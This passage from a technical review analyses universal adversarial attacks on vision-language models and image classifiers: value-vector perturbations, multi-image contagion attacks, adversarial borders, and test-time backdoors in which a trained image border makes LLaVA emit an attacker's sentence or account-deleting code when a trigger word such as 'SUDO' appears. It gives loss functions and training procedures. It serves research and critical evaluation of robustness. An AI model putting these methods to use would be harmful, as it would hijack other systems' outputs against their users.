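It is less certain why the middle layers matter most. One plausible explanation is that a change there can spread between squares of the image through several later layers, while a change in the last layer has none left to spread through. The layer comparison doesn't test this explanation.

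*V-Attack* (2025) gives separate evidence in favour of value vectors, though from the encoder's last attention block. It found that a few channels with very high activation dominate the finished visual tokens, and that randomly chosen tokens attend to unrelated parts of the image. Activation in the value vectors was spread much more evenly across channels, which *V-Attack* interprets as richer local information. A loss on the finished tokens may therefore respond mostly to a few channels, while a loss on the values covers more of what the encoder has extracted.

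The VEV-UAP paper traces the disruption with visualizations of the value vectors and of the language model's attention. On clean images, the value vectors differ from image to image. Under the attack, they show nearly the same striped pattern for every image, for example in layer 23 of CLIP's encoder. This resembles a shift shared by all images, which a later section separates from changes that depend on the image. In the language model, attention becomes blurred and moves to tokens that previously received little. Attention among the text tokens also changes, although the perturbation alters only the image. These visualizations come without summary statistics, so they show the route of the damage better than its size.

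### What happens to the answers

The developers compared VEV-UAP with universal versions of three older attacks. One pushes the image's vector away from the vector of its correct label, one away from the clean image's vector, and one does both. The first table is for LLaVA-1.5 with the 336-pixel CLIP encoder and Vicuna-13B. Its figures are accuracies in per cent, except those for MME, which are summed scores from 14 subtasks.

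| Attack on LLaVA-1.5 | VQAv2 | ScienceQA | TextVQA | POPE, adversarial split | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 73.4 | 61.3 | 85.6 | 1521.2 |
| Away from the label | 69.6 | 69.4 | 54.1 | 80.6 | 1217.7 |
| Away from the clean image | 72.1 | 71.8 | 55.4 | 80.1 | 1367.5 |
| Both | 74.7 | 70.0 | 56.2 | 79.8 | 1289.1 |
| VEV-UAP | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 50.1 | 10.8 |

POPE's questions are about whether a named object is in the picture, and half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", so random guessing would score about 50. The other scores under VEV-UAP are far below chance. ScienceQA is multiple-choice, so random guessing would score much higher than 0.7%. Each MME image comes with one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 700.

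The scores near zero mean that LLaVA-1.5 has mostly stopped giving usable answers, since a model that had only lost the information in the picture would still guess some answers correctly. The developers report that it often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases. POPE can hide this failure, because a scorer that counts every reply without a "no" as a "yes" would give meaningless text a score of about 50%.

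The effect is much smaller on models with other encoders. The next table gives VQAv2 and TextVQA accuracy in per cent. LLaVA here has the same 336-pixel CLIP encoder as LLaVA-1.5, and the developers used the same pattern for both models.

| Model | VQAv2: clean | VQAv2: best older attack | VQAv2: VEV-UAP | TextVQA: clean | TextVQA: best older attack | TextVQA: VEV-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
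| LLaVA | 56.6 | 43.8 | 2.1 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 2.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.6 | 57.7 | 46.8 | 32.5 | 26.6 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.8 | 45.7 | 42.8 | 59.9 | 47.7 | 43.8 |

VEV-UAP is still the strongest attack in every column, but its lead is only 0.3 points for InstructBLIP on TextVQA and 3 to 4 points for Qwen2.5-VL. The near-total collapse was observed in two models that share one encoder.

The older attacks may also be weak baselines. If they target CLIP's class token, which LLaVA does not use, the comparison can't separate the benefit of attacking value vectors from the benefit of attacking any features that LLaVA uses. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder has no class token, so the older attack must target the visual tokens, and there it performs nearly as well as VEV-UAP. Testing a universal version of Mei and colleagues' visual-token loss, with separate results for the CLIP models, would show how much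 attacking the value vectors contributes.

An attack's success also depends on the distance measure it uses. On ScienceQA, VEV-UAP had a 98.2% success rate against LLaVA-1.5 with the cosine loss but 33.8% with mean squared error. Mei and colleagues found a similar gap on COCO captions at ε = 2, where their attack reduced the score to 10.8 with the cosine loss and 46.9 with Euclidean distance.

### Same encoder, different language model

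InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use the vision encoder EVA-CLIP but have different language models, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA2-7B. One VEV-UAP pattern trained on EVA-CLIP worked on both. An attack on a caption counted as successful when the similarity between the clean and attacked captions, measured with CLIP's text encoder, fell below 0.7. By this measure, the pattern succeeded on 99.1% of images with InstructBLIP and 97.7% with MiniGPT-4. Without any attack, two captions sampled for the same image differed this much in 6.9% of cases with InstructBLIP and 35.0% with MiniGPT-4.

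Attacking a model is much harder when the perturbation was made on a different encoder from the one the model uses. Mei and colleagues made perturbations at ε = 16 on CLIP's encoder and tested them on models with other encoders. The COCO caption score fell from 138.5 to 131.2 for Qwen-VL, a predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL, from 132.3 to 124.9 for mPLUG-Owl2, and from 96.7 to 55.2 for MiniGPT-4. Perturbations made on Qwen-VL's own encoder reduced its score to 19.3 but left LLaVA-1.5 at 119.4, no worse than on clean images.

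Perturbations made on a more robust encoder transferred better. Mei and colleagues used FARE, a version of CLIP's encoder trained further on adversarial images. Perturbations made on FARE reduced MiniGPT-4's score to 8.9 and Qwen-VL's to 101.4. Mei and colleagues argue that small, model-specific changes don't work on FARE, so the optimiser has to find changes that harm many encoders.

### How JPEG compression affects VEV-UAP

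In another test of VEV-UAP, the attacked images were saved as JPEG files at quality 90, a mild compression, and each model was asked to name the main object. The table counts an attack as successful if the similarity between the clean and attacked answers fell below 0.9. The second column shows how often two answers to the same clean image fell below that threshold.

| Model | Clean images (%) | VEV-UAP (%) | VEV-UAP after JPEG (%) | Best older attack after JPEG (%) |
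|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.4 | 96.1 | 49.3 | 21.7 |
| LLaVA, 224-pixel CLIP | 22.1 | 97.5 | 63.5 | 50.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.5 | 94.1 | 71.3 | 41.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 42.5 | 89.9 | 80.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.4 | 96.4 | 88.5 | 65.9 |

VEV-UAP survives compression better than the older attacks, but barely visible compression halves its success rate on LLaVA-1.5, the model it had damaged most. The test covers object naming and captioning but not question answering, so it is unknown whether the near-zero question-answering scores would stay that low after compression. The clean results don't include compressed images, so some of the changed answers may come from JPEG itself.

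### When the attacker controls only some of the images

Some VLMs take several images in one prompt, and an attacker may control only a few of them, such as the advertisements on a web page that a model reads. Damaging the encoder's features for those images has little effect on the others, because the encoder processes each image separately. The features of clean and perturbed images are first combined in the language model. *LAMP* therefore trains universal perturbations through the language model's layers, with no loss on the encoder.

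The surrogate is Mantis-CLIP, a model for multi-image prompts. The attack trains two patterns with ε = 12 on 17,000 samples and adds them to two images in each prompt. It minimises a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | Quantity to minimise | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | −log(1 − P), averaged over tokens, where P is the probability of the correct next token | Make correct words improbable |
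| Hidden states | cosine similarity between clean and attacked internal vectors, averaged over layers | Push the internal vectors away from their clean values |
| Attention distance | −(Hausdorff distance between clean and attacked attention weights) | Change attention strongly in at least some places |
| Contagion | −(attention that clean tokens pay to perturbed tokens) | Draw clean images and text towards the perturbed images |
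| Index suppression | attention that image tokens pay to labels such as "image 1" | Make the attack work at any position in the prompt |

The Hausdorff distance measures the worst mismatch between two sets, whereas an average would hide a large local change among many small ones. The last two terms have weight 1.2 and the others have weight 1. With equal weights, the success rate was only slightly lower (72.9%, compared with 73.4%).

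The contagion term spreads the effect to clean images. A language model, like the encoder, builds each token's new content from the values of the tokens it attends to. If the tokens of a clean image attend strongly to a perturbed image earlier in the prompt, they take in its distorted content, and the model then answers from distorted internal vectors for the clean image too. *LAMP* measures this with a contamination index, which multiplies the attention from each clean token to each perturbed token by the distance between their internal vectors and averages the products. The contagion term raised the index from 0.14 to 0.31.

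The index should rise when the contagion term is added, because it includes the attention that the term rewards. The term's effect on answers is also unclear. On the Mantis-Eval benchmark, the analysis of the index gives a success rate of 61.1% without the term and 73.4% with it, but the ablation table gives 70.3% without it. The term therefore adds either about 12 percentage points or about 3.

Perturbing the first two images worked best, and perturbing the last two worked slightly less well. Language models of this kind attend only to earlier tokens, so perturbed images at the end cannot affect the tokens of the images before them. They can still affect the question and the answer that follow, which may be why the attack was only slightly weaker.

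*LAMP* reports an average success rate of 75.8% across seven target models and five benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for the strongest older attack in each case. One of the older attacks, Doubly-UAP, an earlier version of VEV-UAP, reached 56.9% on Mantis-CLIP and Mantis-Eval, compared with 73.4% for LAMP. The damage Doubly-UAP does to the encoder is less effective when the model can still process the other images.

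These success rates are hard to interpret because any incorrect answer counts as a success, and the comparison tables give no error rate for clean images. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, so a model can get many wrong without any attack. The new method averages 71.9% on its own surrogate and 79.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat, which it never trained on. C-PGC shows the same pattern, with 51.7% on the surrogate and 64.7% on Qwen-VL-Chat for Mantis-Eval. Perturbations rarely work better on unseen models than on their surrogate, so the likelier explanation is that Qwen-VL-Chat makes more errors on clean images. Two of the older attacks also have identical figures on all five benchmarks for Mantis-CLIP, which suggests a copying error.

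The defence table has the same kind of problem. *LAMP* tests one defence that adds random noise to inputs and another that looks for runs of very similar queries. The attack's success rate on Mantis-Eval was 70.2% with the first and 69.2% with the second, slightly below the 73.4% without a defence. Both defences are designed against attackers who query the target repeatedly. This attacker sends the target nothing until the pattern is finished, so the defences have little to disrupt or detect. The table also lists 56.3% and 20.2% for an older attack, but a second table in the paper lists the same two figures for a different attack. The defence tests do not include JPEG compression.

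## Building a border that works on every image

The perturbations in the last two sections change every pixel of an image a little, whereas a border leaves the picture inside it unchanged. Żołna and colleagues called this design adversarial framing. They had in mind someone who uploads videos with forbidden content and wants to get past the website's automatic filter without distracting viewers. They attacked image and video classifiers, but their method only requires that the attacker can compute gradients through the model, so it also applies to VLMs.

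### The training loop

Let W be the width of the border, and let f_y(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y of image x. Around the outside of an image of h by w pixels, the border has 2W(h + w + 2W) pixels with three colour values each. For a 224-pixel square image and W = 4, that makes 3,648 pixels and 10,944 numbers to optimise. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw a random starting value for each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Call the whole set θ̂.
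2. Pass each number through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), to get the pixel values of the border.
3. Put this same border around every image in a batch of 32.
4. Run the classifier on the batch and compute the average of log f_y.
5. Adjust θ̂ in the direction that lowers this average, then return to step 2 with the next batch.

Over N training images, the loop therefore solves

minimise over θ̂: (1/N) · Σᵢ log f_yᵢ( xᵢ surrounded by σ(θ̂) )

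This is the average-loss problem from the first section, with the limit ε replaced by a limit on where the changes go. The optimiser may push the numbers in θ̂ to any size, so the sigmoid maps them to valid pixel values, between 0 and 1. About two thirds of the starting values lie between −1 and 1, which gives pixel values between 0.27 and 0.73, so the border begins as fairly muted noise. The slope of the sigmoid, σ(1 − σ), is close to zero at both ends of the range, so a pixel value that has reached an extreme is slow to leave it.

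On ImageNet, Żołna and colleagues went through the training images five times. They measured all their results on validation images, which they had not used in training.

Applying the finished border to a new image takes one step, which is to attach it.

### Results on ImageNet

Żołna and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters instead of cutting it into tokens. They compared the trained border with a random-noise border and a black one. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent on the full validation set. Its accuracy without a border is 76.13%. The second column is calculated from the formula above.

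| Width (pixels) | Share of the enlarged image (%) | Trained border | Random noise | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 10.53 | 70.13 | 72.99 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.44 | 67.63 | 72.90 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.11 | 68.36 | 72.39 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 0.10 | 67.25 | 72.34 |

The black border lowers the classifier's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and the noise border lowers it by 6 to 9. Both borders go around the outside of the picture and hide none of it, so these losses come from the unfamiliar edge and the larger canvas. The trained border lowers accuracy by about 66 points when it is one pixel wide, and nearly all accuracy is lost at two pixels or more.

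A classifier that always gave the same answer would get 0.1% accuracy on 1,000 equally common classes, and the attacked classifier nearly did so. It labelled most of the attacked images "maypole", which was usually the most common label again when the training was repeated from scratch. The developers guess that a colourful border can easily resemble this colourful object. The attack was not trained to produce any particular label, but it still favoured one, as the full-image patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also did.

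To check whether the attack depended on ImageNet's maypole class or could produce any answer an attacker wanted, Żołna and colleagues picked eight target classes at random and trained 4-pixel borders to raise the target's probability instead of lowering the correct class's. On average, the classifier assigned 99.66% of images to the target class, and the lowest rate among the eight was 99.15%.

All these attacks are white-box. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) later removed the need for weights or a surrogate model. Its random search uses only the target's output scores and reaches very high untargeted success rates with borders 2 pixels wide on 224-pixel images. However, the search has to query the model for each image it attacks, so it loses the main convenience of a universal border, which is that the same border can be reused on new images.

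### Results on video

For video, Żołna and colleagues put the same border around every frame so that it wouldn't flicker. They attacked a version of the ResNeXt-101 network that takes clips of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels. They tested it on UCF101, a set of videos of people performing 101 kinds of action. Accuracy without a border was 85.95%.

| Width (pixels) | Share of each enlarged frame (%) | Trained border | Random noise | Black |
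|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 65.77 | 82.57 | 84.94 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 22.12 | 80.53 | 84.73 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 9.45 | 81.11 | 84.75 |
| 4 | 12.9 | 2.05 | 79.74 | 84.59 |

The attack still works on the video classifier, but the border has to cover a larger share of the frame. A border that covers 6.8% of the area leaves the video classifier with 22.12% accuracy and the image classifier with 0.10%. Part of the gap comes from the video's lower resolution, because the 2-pixel border on a video frame has only 2,736 numbers to optimise, a quarter as many as the 4-pixel border on an ImageNet picture. The 1-pixel border on ImageNet has almost the same number, 2,700, and it left the image classifier with 10.53% accuracy. The video classifier therefore seems somewhat harder to fool with a border, though two networks on two datasets are weak evidence.

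Later work extended the idea to video. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) optimises a new border for each video and uses it to test defences. *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2019) leaves the clip unchanged and adds a few frames to it, for example ones with the text "thanks for watching". It perturbs only the added frames, using one pattern for many videos.

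### Four places to put the border

Adding the border around the outside of an image makes the image larger. ResNet-50 accepts images of different sizes, but many models don't, so Żołna and colleagues compared four placements on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Placement | W = 1 | W = 2 | W = 3 | W = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the canvas and add the border outside | 10.53 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
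| Add the border outside, then shrink everything to the original size | 56.12 | 20.00 | 5.32 | 1.19 |
| Shrink the image, then add the border | 33.87 | 1.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Cover the edge of the image with the border | 43.78 | 3.20 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

At a width of 4 pixels, all four placements leave the classifier almost useless. With a thinner border, shrinking the bordered image from 226 to 224 pixels, a change of less than 1%, raised accuracy from 10.53% to 56.12%, because resizing blends the border with the pixels next to it. This row reuses the border from the first row, so it does not show how well a border trained with the resizing step would work.

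The gap between the first and third rows at W = 1 is harder to explain. The two borders have nearly the same number of pixels (900 and 892), and each was trained for its own placement. One possible reason is that ResNet-50 reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid of positions and a 226-pixel image to an 8 by 8 grid. The extra row and column are at the bottom and right edges, where the larger canvas has its border. If so, the advantage of enlarging the canvas is specific to this kind of network.

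Covering the image's edge with the border worked a little worse than shrinking the image to fit inside it. However, the border had been trained on shrunken images, which may explain part of the difference.

LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels. Anything larger is resized, so an attacker who enlarges the canvas ends up with the second placement, the weakest of the four. The last two placements suit such a model because both produce a picture of the right size. Shrinking the photograph first keeps the whole scene. A 6-pixel border reduces the photograph from 336 to 324 pixels across, a 3.6% loss in scale that few people would notice. Covering the edge hides 7.0% of the picture, but it is the only option for an attacker who can overlay the image and can't rescale it.

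Vision transformers are another reason to work at the exact input size. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that patches made for these models by earlier methods must line up precisely with the squares that the model cuts the image into. A border fixed to the edge of a 336-pixel picture always lines up the same way, but resizing or cropping the picture ruins the alignment.

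### How many visual tokens a border touches

The number of pixels in a border that stays within the canvas follows from subtracting the inner square from the whole. On a canvas of S by S pixels, a border of width b covers

S² − (S − 2b)² = 4b(S − b) pixels

*Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses a default border 6 pixels wide and default corner patches 32 pixels on a side. On LLaVA-1.5's canvas, the border covers 4 · 6 · 330 = 7,920 of 112,896 pixels, or 7.0%.

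The canvas's 576 visual tokens form a grid of 24 by 24 squares. Any border up to 14 pixels wide falls inside the outermost ring of 4 · (24 − 1) = 92 squares. The 6-pixel border therefore touches 92 tokens, or 16% of the total, while altering 7.0% of the pixels. A 32-pixel corner patch reaches into three squares in each direction, so it touches nine tokens, and patches in all four corners touch 36.

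The next table gives the same calculation for other shapes. The patches in the last two rows are enlarged to about the same area as the 6-pixel border.

| Design on a 336-pixel canvas | Pixels altered (%) | Tokens touched | Tokens covered completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border, 1 pixel wide | 1.2 | 92 | 0 |
| Border, 6 pixels wide | 7.0 | 92 | 0 |
| Border, 14 pixels wide | 16.0 | 92 | 92 |
| Four corner patches, 32 pixels | 3.6 | 36 | 16 |
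| Four corner patches, 45 pixels | 7.2 | 64 | 36 |
| One square patch, 89 pixels, in a corner | 7.0 | 49 | 36 |

The border is long and thin, so it reaches more tokens than the patches do at equal area, though it controls each one less completely. This may explain why borders are strong against VLMs. LLaVA's language model takes all 576 image tokens as input, and a border gives the attacker some control over 92 of them from the encoder's first layer on. The encoder's attention then spreads the effect inwards.

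The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. Croce and Hein (2022) came closest to testing it in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*. They optimised patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the size of one token in their transformers, and placed them either exactly over one token or where four tokens meet, covering a quarter of each. On an ordinary DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, both placements reduced accuracy to 0.0%, though the patch over one token raised the loss much more. On XCiT-S, a transformer with some convolutional layers, the patch over four tokens worked slightly better, leaving 4.9% accuracy compared with 6.7% for the patch over one. After adversarial training (training on perturbed images), the figures for DeiT-S were 22.5% and 24.7%.

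These differences are small, and both placements gave 0.0% on DeiT-S, so they can't be ranked on that model. The patches were also image-specific, with a position chosen for each image. A universal border can't be adapted in this way, so the number of tokens might matter more for it. The results do show that a patch can succeed without lining up with the token grid, provided the attacker optimises it in the position where it will be used.

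The pattern in the altered pixels matters far more than the number of tokens they touch. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), Gu, Tresp and Qin applied ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, at their highest strength to 32 of an image's 196 tokens, or 16%, the same share that the border touches. Only 1.8% of the images that DeiT-small had classified correctly changed label. When they instead optimised the pixels of a single token for each image, 61.5% changed label, and with four tokens all of them did.

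The hypothesis also has nothing to say about the original result. ResNet-50 has no tokens, and a 2-pixel border destroyed its accuracy anyway.

### Why the edge is not a weak position

A border sits as far as possible from the main subject, which could make it less effective against models that rely mostly on the centre of the image. When Gu and colleagues moved an adversarial patch the size of one token around the image, it fooled ResNet-18, a convolutional network, most often near the centre. It worked about equally well everywhere on DeiT-tiny, a transformer, presumably because attention can connect any two squares of the image directly. CLIP's transformer encoders have the same kind of attention, so an attacker may lose little by staying at the edge.

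Croce and Hein also tested 2-pixel borders, optimised for each image, on seven classifiers adversarially trained with faint full-image noise. Accuracy fell from 66–73% to 18.7–25.8%. DeiT-S, a transformer, kept the most accuracy, so at least among adversarially trained models, a transformer is no easier to attack with a border than a convolutional network.

To see how the border affects ResNet-50 internally, Żołna and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of how much each region of an image contributes to a class's score. On clean images, the heatmap highlighted the pictured object. With the border attached, it highlighted the edges of the image instead, although the object was still fully visible. They show this for a few examples and give no statistics.

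Measurements by Gu and colleagues make the finding a little surprising. They computed how strongly each pixel influences the output and added up the share inside an adversarial patch. On DeiT-small, a patch covering 0.5% of the image accounted for about 2% of the total influence. On ResNet-50 it accounted for only 0.4% to 0.6%, about what its area would suggest, even though it still fooled the network.

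The two results come from different methods, which may fully explain why they differ. Another possible explanation is that the patches were image-specific, while the border was universal. A universal border has to supply the evidence for "maypole" itself because it can't rely on the contents of a particular picture, as an image-specific patch can. A heatmap for "maypole" would then naturally highlight the edge.

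## A border that acts only when the question contains a trigger word

The borders of Żołna and colleagues spoil a classifier's output on every image, so anyone who relies on the classifier would soon notice. A VLM that writes answers also takes a question, and an attacker can make the border's effect depend on that question. Lu and colleagues did this with AnyDoor, an early test of universal borders on such models. They wanted LLaVA-1.5 to answer ordinary questions as if the border weren't there, but to write a sentence of the attacker's choosing when the question contained a trigger word.

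Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. An attacker usually plants one by corrupting the training data so that the model learns to react to the trigger. AnyDoor leaves the model and its training data unchanged, and *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) contrasts it with training-time attacks for that reason. The attacker plants the backdoor through the image and activates it through the text. Lu and colleagues argue that this division makes sense because an optimiser has far more freedom with pixels than with words, while words are easier to supply at a chosen moment. They imagine a sticker on a robot's camera that adds the pattern to everything the robot photographs, so that anyone who knows the trigger could set off the harmful behaviour by talking to the robot. They describe these demonstrations as mainly conceptual.

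### A loss with two parts

Write f(x, q) for the model's answer to question q about image x, b(x) for the image with the border, q⁺ for the question with the trigger added, and s for the attacker's sentence. The ideal border satisfies two conditions for every image and question:

f( b(x), q ) = f( x, q )

f( b(x), q⁺ ) = s

Training approximates this with K pairs of images and questions:

minimise over b: (1/K) · Σₖ [ w₁·L( f(b(xₖ), qₖ⁺), s ) + w₂·L( f(b(xₖ), qₖ), f(xₖ, qₖ) ) ]

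L is small when the model gives the desired text a high probability. The term with weight w₁ implements the attack. The term with weight w₂ keeps the image's content available to the model by pushing its answer about the bordered image to match its answer about the clean one. Most of the attacks in the earlier sections are designed to prevent this.

The preservation term uses the model's answer on the clean image as its standard, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct answer. If the model misreads a clean image, an ideal border would preserve the mistake.

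LLaVA's encoder never receives the question, so it produces the same visual tokens whether or not the trigger is there. Those tokens must describe the picture well enough for the model to answer ordinary questions, and must also make the language model produce the attacker's sentence when the trigger appears. An attack on the encoder alone cannot make its effect depend on a word in the question, so the attacker must also compute gradients through the language model, which requires white-box access to the whole VLM.

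At each of 500 steps, the algorithm draws a batch of pairs, runs the model with and without the trigger, and adds the two losses. It then computes the pixel gradient with ordinary momentum, sets it to zero outside the border, and updates the border.

### Three forms of perturbation on three sets of questions

Lu and colleagues trained each perturbation on 40 or 80 image-question pairs and tested it on 200 others. They mainly attacked LLaVA-1.5 with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. Besides VQAv2, they used SVIT, a set of reasoning questions that GPT-4 wrote about photographs, and a synthetic set of their own, for which they generated images from MSCOCO captions with DALL-E and questions about those images with GPT-4.

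The default trigger was "SUDO" and the default target was "I want to destroy the whole world together". The attack success rate here is the share of test questions containing the trigger that the model answered with exactly the target sentence. A looser count, which also accepts longer answers that contain the sentence, is at most 3.5 points higher in the main results.

The table shows these rates as percentages for perturbations trained on 40 pairs. The shares of altered pixels are based on LLaVA-1.5's canvas of 336 by 336 pixels.

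| Form and size | Pixels altered (%) | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, ε = 32 | 100 | 52.5 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Full image, ε = 48 | 100 | 56.5 | 77.5 | 90.5 |
| Corner patches, 32 pixels | 3.6 | 3.0 | 65.0 | 85.0 |
| Corner patches, 48 pixels | 8.2 | 87.5 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| Border, 6 pixels | 7.0 | 89.5 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| Border, 7 pixels | 8.2 | 90.5 | 95.5 | 87.0 |
| Border, 8 pixels | 9.3 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 96.5 |

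At the default sizes (ε = 32, 32-pixel corners and a 6-pixel border), the border works best on all three sets and far outperforms the corner patches on VQAv2. The corner patches come last on VQAv2 but beat the full-image perturbation on SVIT and the DALL-E set.

However, the default 32-pixel corners alter only about half as many pixels as the default 6-pixel border, so the 48-pixel corners are a fairer comparison. Against those, the border's lead on VQAv2 shrinks to 2 points, or four of the 200 test questions. The border is 1 point behind on SVIT and half a point ahead on the DALL-E set. A 7-pixel border is closer still in area, altering 9,212 pixels compared with 9,216 for the 48-pixel corners. It is 3 points ahead on VQAv2, half a point behind on SVIT and 8 points behind on the DALL-E set. Lu and colleagues call the border the most effective form on all three sets, but the results at similar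 area don't support a ranking.

The 3.0% for small corner patches on VQAv2 looks more like a failed optimisation than a limit on what patches can do. The same patches reached 50.5% when trained on 80 pairs. Corner patches of 40 pixels, which still cover less area than the 6-pixel border, reached 78.5% when trained on 40 pairs.

The full-image perturbation is the weakest form in most settings, although its ε of 32 is nearly three times the 12 that ETU and C-PGC use. Raising ε to 64 gave only 77.0% on VQAv2 and did worse than 32 on SVIT. Noise this strong is no longer faint, so the full-image form also loses its usual advantage.

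Doubling the training pairs to 80 unexpectedly lowered the 8-pixel border's success on SVIT from 95.0% to 72.5%, and the 48-pixel corners' success from 96.0% to 70.0%. Full-image noise at ε = 48 did better than both on those 80 pairs, at 80.0%. The tables give a single figure for each setting, and swings this large suggest that repeated training runs would differ by more than many of the gaps between forms of perturbation.

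### How much of the ordinary answer survives

To test the preservation term, Lu and colleagues asked questions without the trigger about images with the border and compared the model's answers with its answers about the clean images. They used two standard measures of shared wording, on a scale from 0 to 100, where identical answers score 100. BLEU@4 counts the runs of up to four words that two texts have in common, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. The table gives BLEU@4 before the slash and ROUGE-L after it, again for 40 training pairs.

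| Form and size | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, ε = 32 | 34.3 / 65.4 | 32.6 / 51.8 | 48.9 / 76.4 |
| Corner patches, 32 pixels | 60.1 / 80.2 | 33.7 / 54.3 | 50.7 / 78.4 |
| Corner patches, 48 pixels | 44.9 / 68.8 | 28.2 / 49.8 | 44.1 / 73.8 |
| Border, 6 pixels | 45.1 / 73.1 | 41.4 / 61.3 | 46.6 / 76.0 |
| Border, 7 pixels | 48.5 / 76.1 | 39.9 / 60.8 | 51.9 / 78.9 |

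The 6-pixel border's scores of 45.1 and 73.1 on VQAv2 mean that the answers keep much of their wording but still change considerably. At equal area, the 7-pixel border preserves the answers better than the 48-pixel corners on all three sets and by both measures, a more consistent difference than any in attack success. This may be because each corner patch completely covers several visual tokens, while a border this thin leaves some of the photograph in every token.

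Neither measure tests whether an answer is right, so a correct paraphrase can score badly and a long answer with one wrong noun can score well. A control with a plain border would help, because any change to the image can alter the wording a little. The failed attacks are a rough substitute for this control. When the target was a line of code that deletes a user's account, a 6-pixel border never produced it on SVIT or the DALL-E set. BLEU@4 without the trigger was still only 52.2 and 57.9 respectively, about 11 points above the scores of the working borders. Much of the change in wording therefore occurs even when the attack doesn't work.

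InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 allow a stricter test because they answer VQAv2 questions in a word or two, so Lu and colleagues could count exact matches with the clean answers. On ordinary questions, 60.5% of answers matched on one model and 73.0% on the other. Some of the changed answers may still be correct.

Adjusting the weights w₁ and w₂ does not reliably trade attack success against preservation. On VQAv2, doubling the weight of the attack term raised success from 89.5% to 92.5% and lowered BLEU@4 from 45.1 to 33.2, as expected. Doubling the weight of the preservation term lowered both success and BLEU@4, to 86.0% and 39.4. On the DALL-E set, doubling the attack weight lowered success from 95.5% to 85.0% and improved preservation. Random weights that sum to 1 matched or exceeded equal weights in attack success on every set, but slightly lowered BLEU@4 on two of the three.

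More training data helped more clearly on VQAv2 than on SVIT. With 200 pairs from VQAv2, the 6-pixel border reached 96.5% success and a BLEU@4 of 56.0. On SVIT, BLEU@4 stayed between 38 and 43 regardless of the number of pairs.

### Other triggers, targets and models

A border works only for the trigger and target it was trained on, but an attacker can train a new border for a different pair without changing the model. Lu and colleagues tried several pairs with the 6-pixel border. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

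| Trigger and target | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 89.5 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| Trained on "SUDO", tested on "sudo" | 59.5 | 90.5 | 78.0 |
| Garbled trigger, "$#%" | 70.5 | 92.0 | 72.0 |
| Trigger at a random place in the question | 86.5 | 73.5 | 92.0 |
| Line of code as the target | 46.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten random pairs | 65.1 | 89.3 | 90.6 |

Lu and colleagues present the lowercase result as evidence of flexibility. It also shows that the border responds to more than the exact trigger the attacker specified. "Sudo" is an ordinary command on Linux computers, so someone who asks about a screenshot of a terminal could set off the attack by accident.

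Placing the trigger at random harms answers to ordinary questions, which the success rates don't show. BLEU@4 on those questions fell to 33.8 on VQAv2, 16.8 on the DALL-E set and 7.8 on SVIT, where the answers had almost nothing in common with the clean ones. When the trigger is absent, a border that reacts to it anywhere in the question seems to disturb the model much more than one that reacts to it only in a fixed position.

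Lu and colleagues attribute the failures with code as the target to the 500-step limit and suggest training for longer, but they don't report a longer run.

On the larger LLaVA-1.5, with 13 billion parameters, the border's success rate on VQAv2 stayed at 89.5%, although BLEU@4 fell from 45.1 to 36.0. The success rate of full-image noise at ε = 48 fell from 56.5% to 45.0%. On MiniGPT-4, the border produced the target for only 43.0% of the questions with the trigger, and BLEU@4 without the trigger was 12.5. Both scores are low, which suggests that making the border act only when the trigger is present is harder on some models than on others. Lu and colleagues also put the border on video frames and show that the attack can work as the scene changes, but they give examples rather than success rates.

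### Attack success after image corruption

A border that someone posts online or sticks to a lens will rarely reach the model unchanged. Lu and colleagues tested the 6-pixel border after cropping, resizing and rescaling, which they report together, and after adding Gaussian noise. Each cell gives attack success in per cent, then BLEU@4 without the trigger.

| Operation | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E set |
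|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 / 45.1 | 95.0 / 41.4 | 95.5 / 46.6 |
| Crop, resize, rescale | 90.5 / 38.7 | 90.5 / 38.7 | 95.5 / 46.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.0 / 43.2 | 85.5 / 38.6 | 45.5 / 56.3 |

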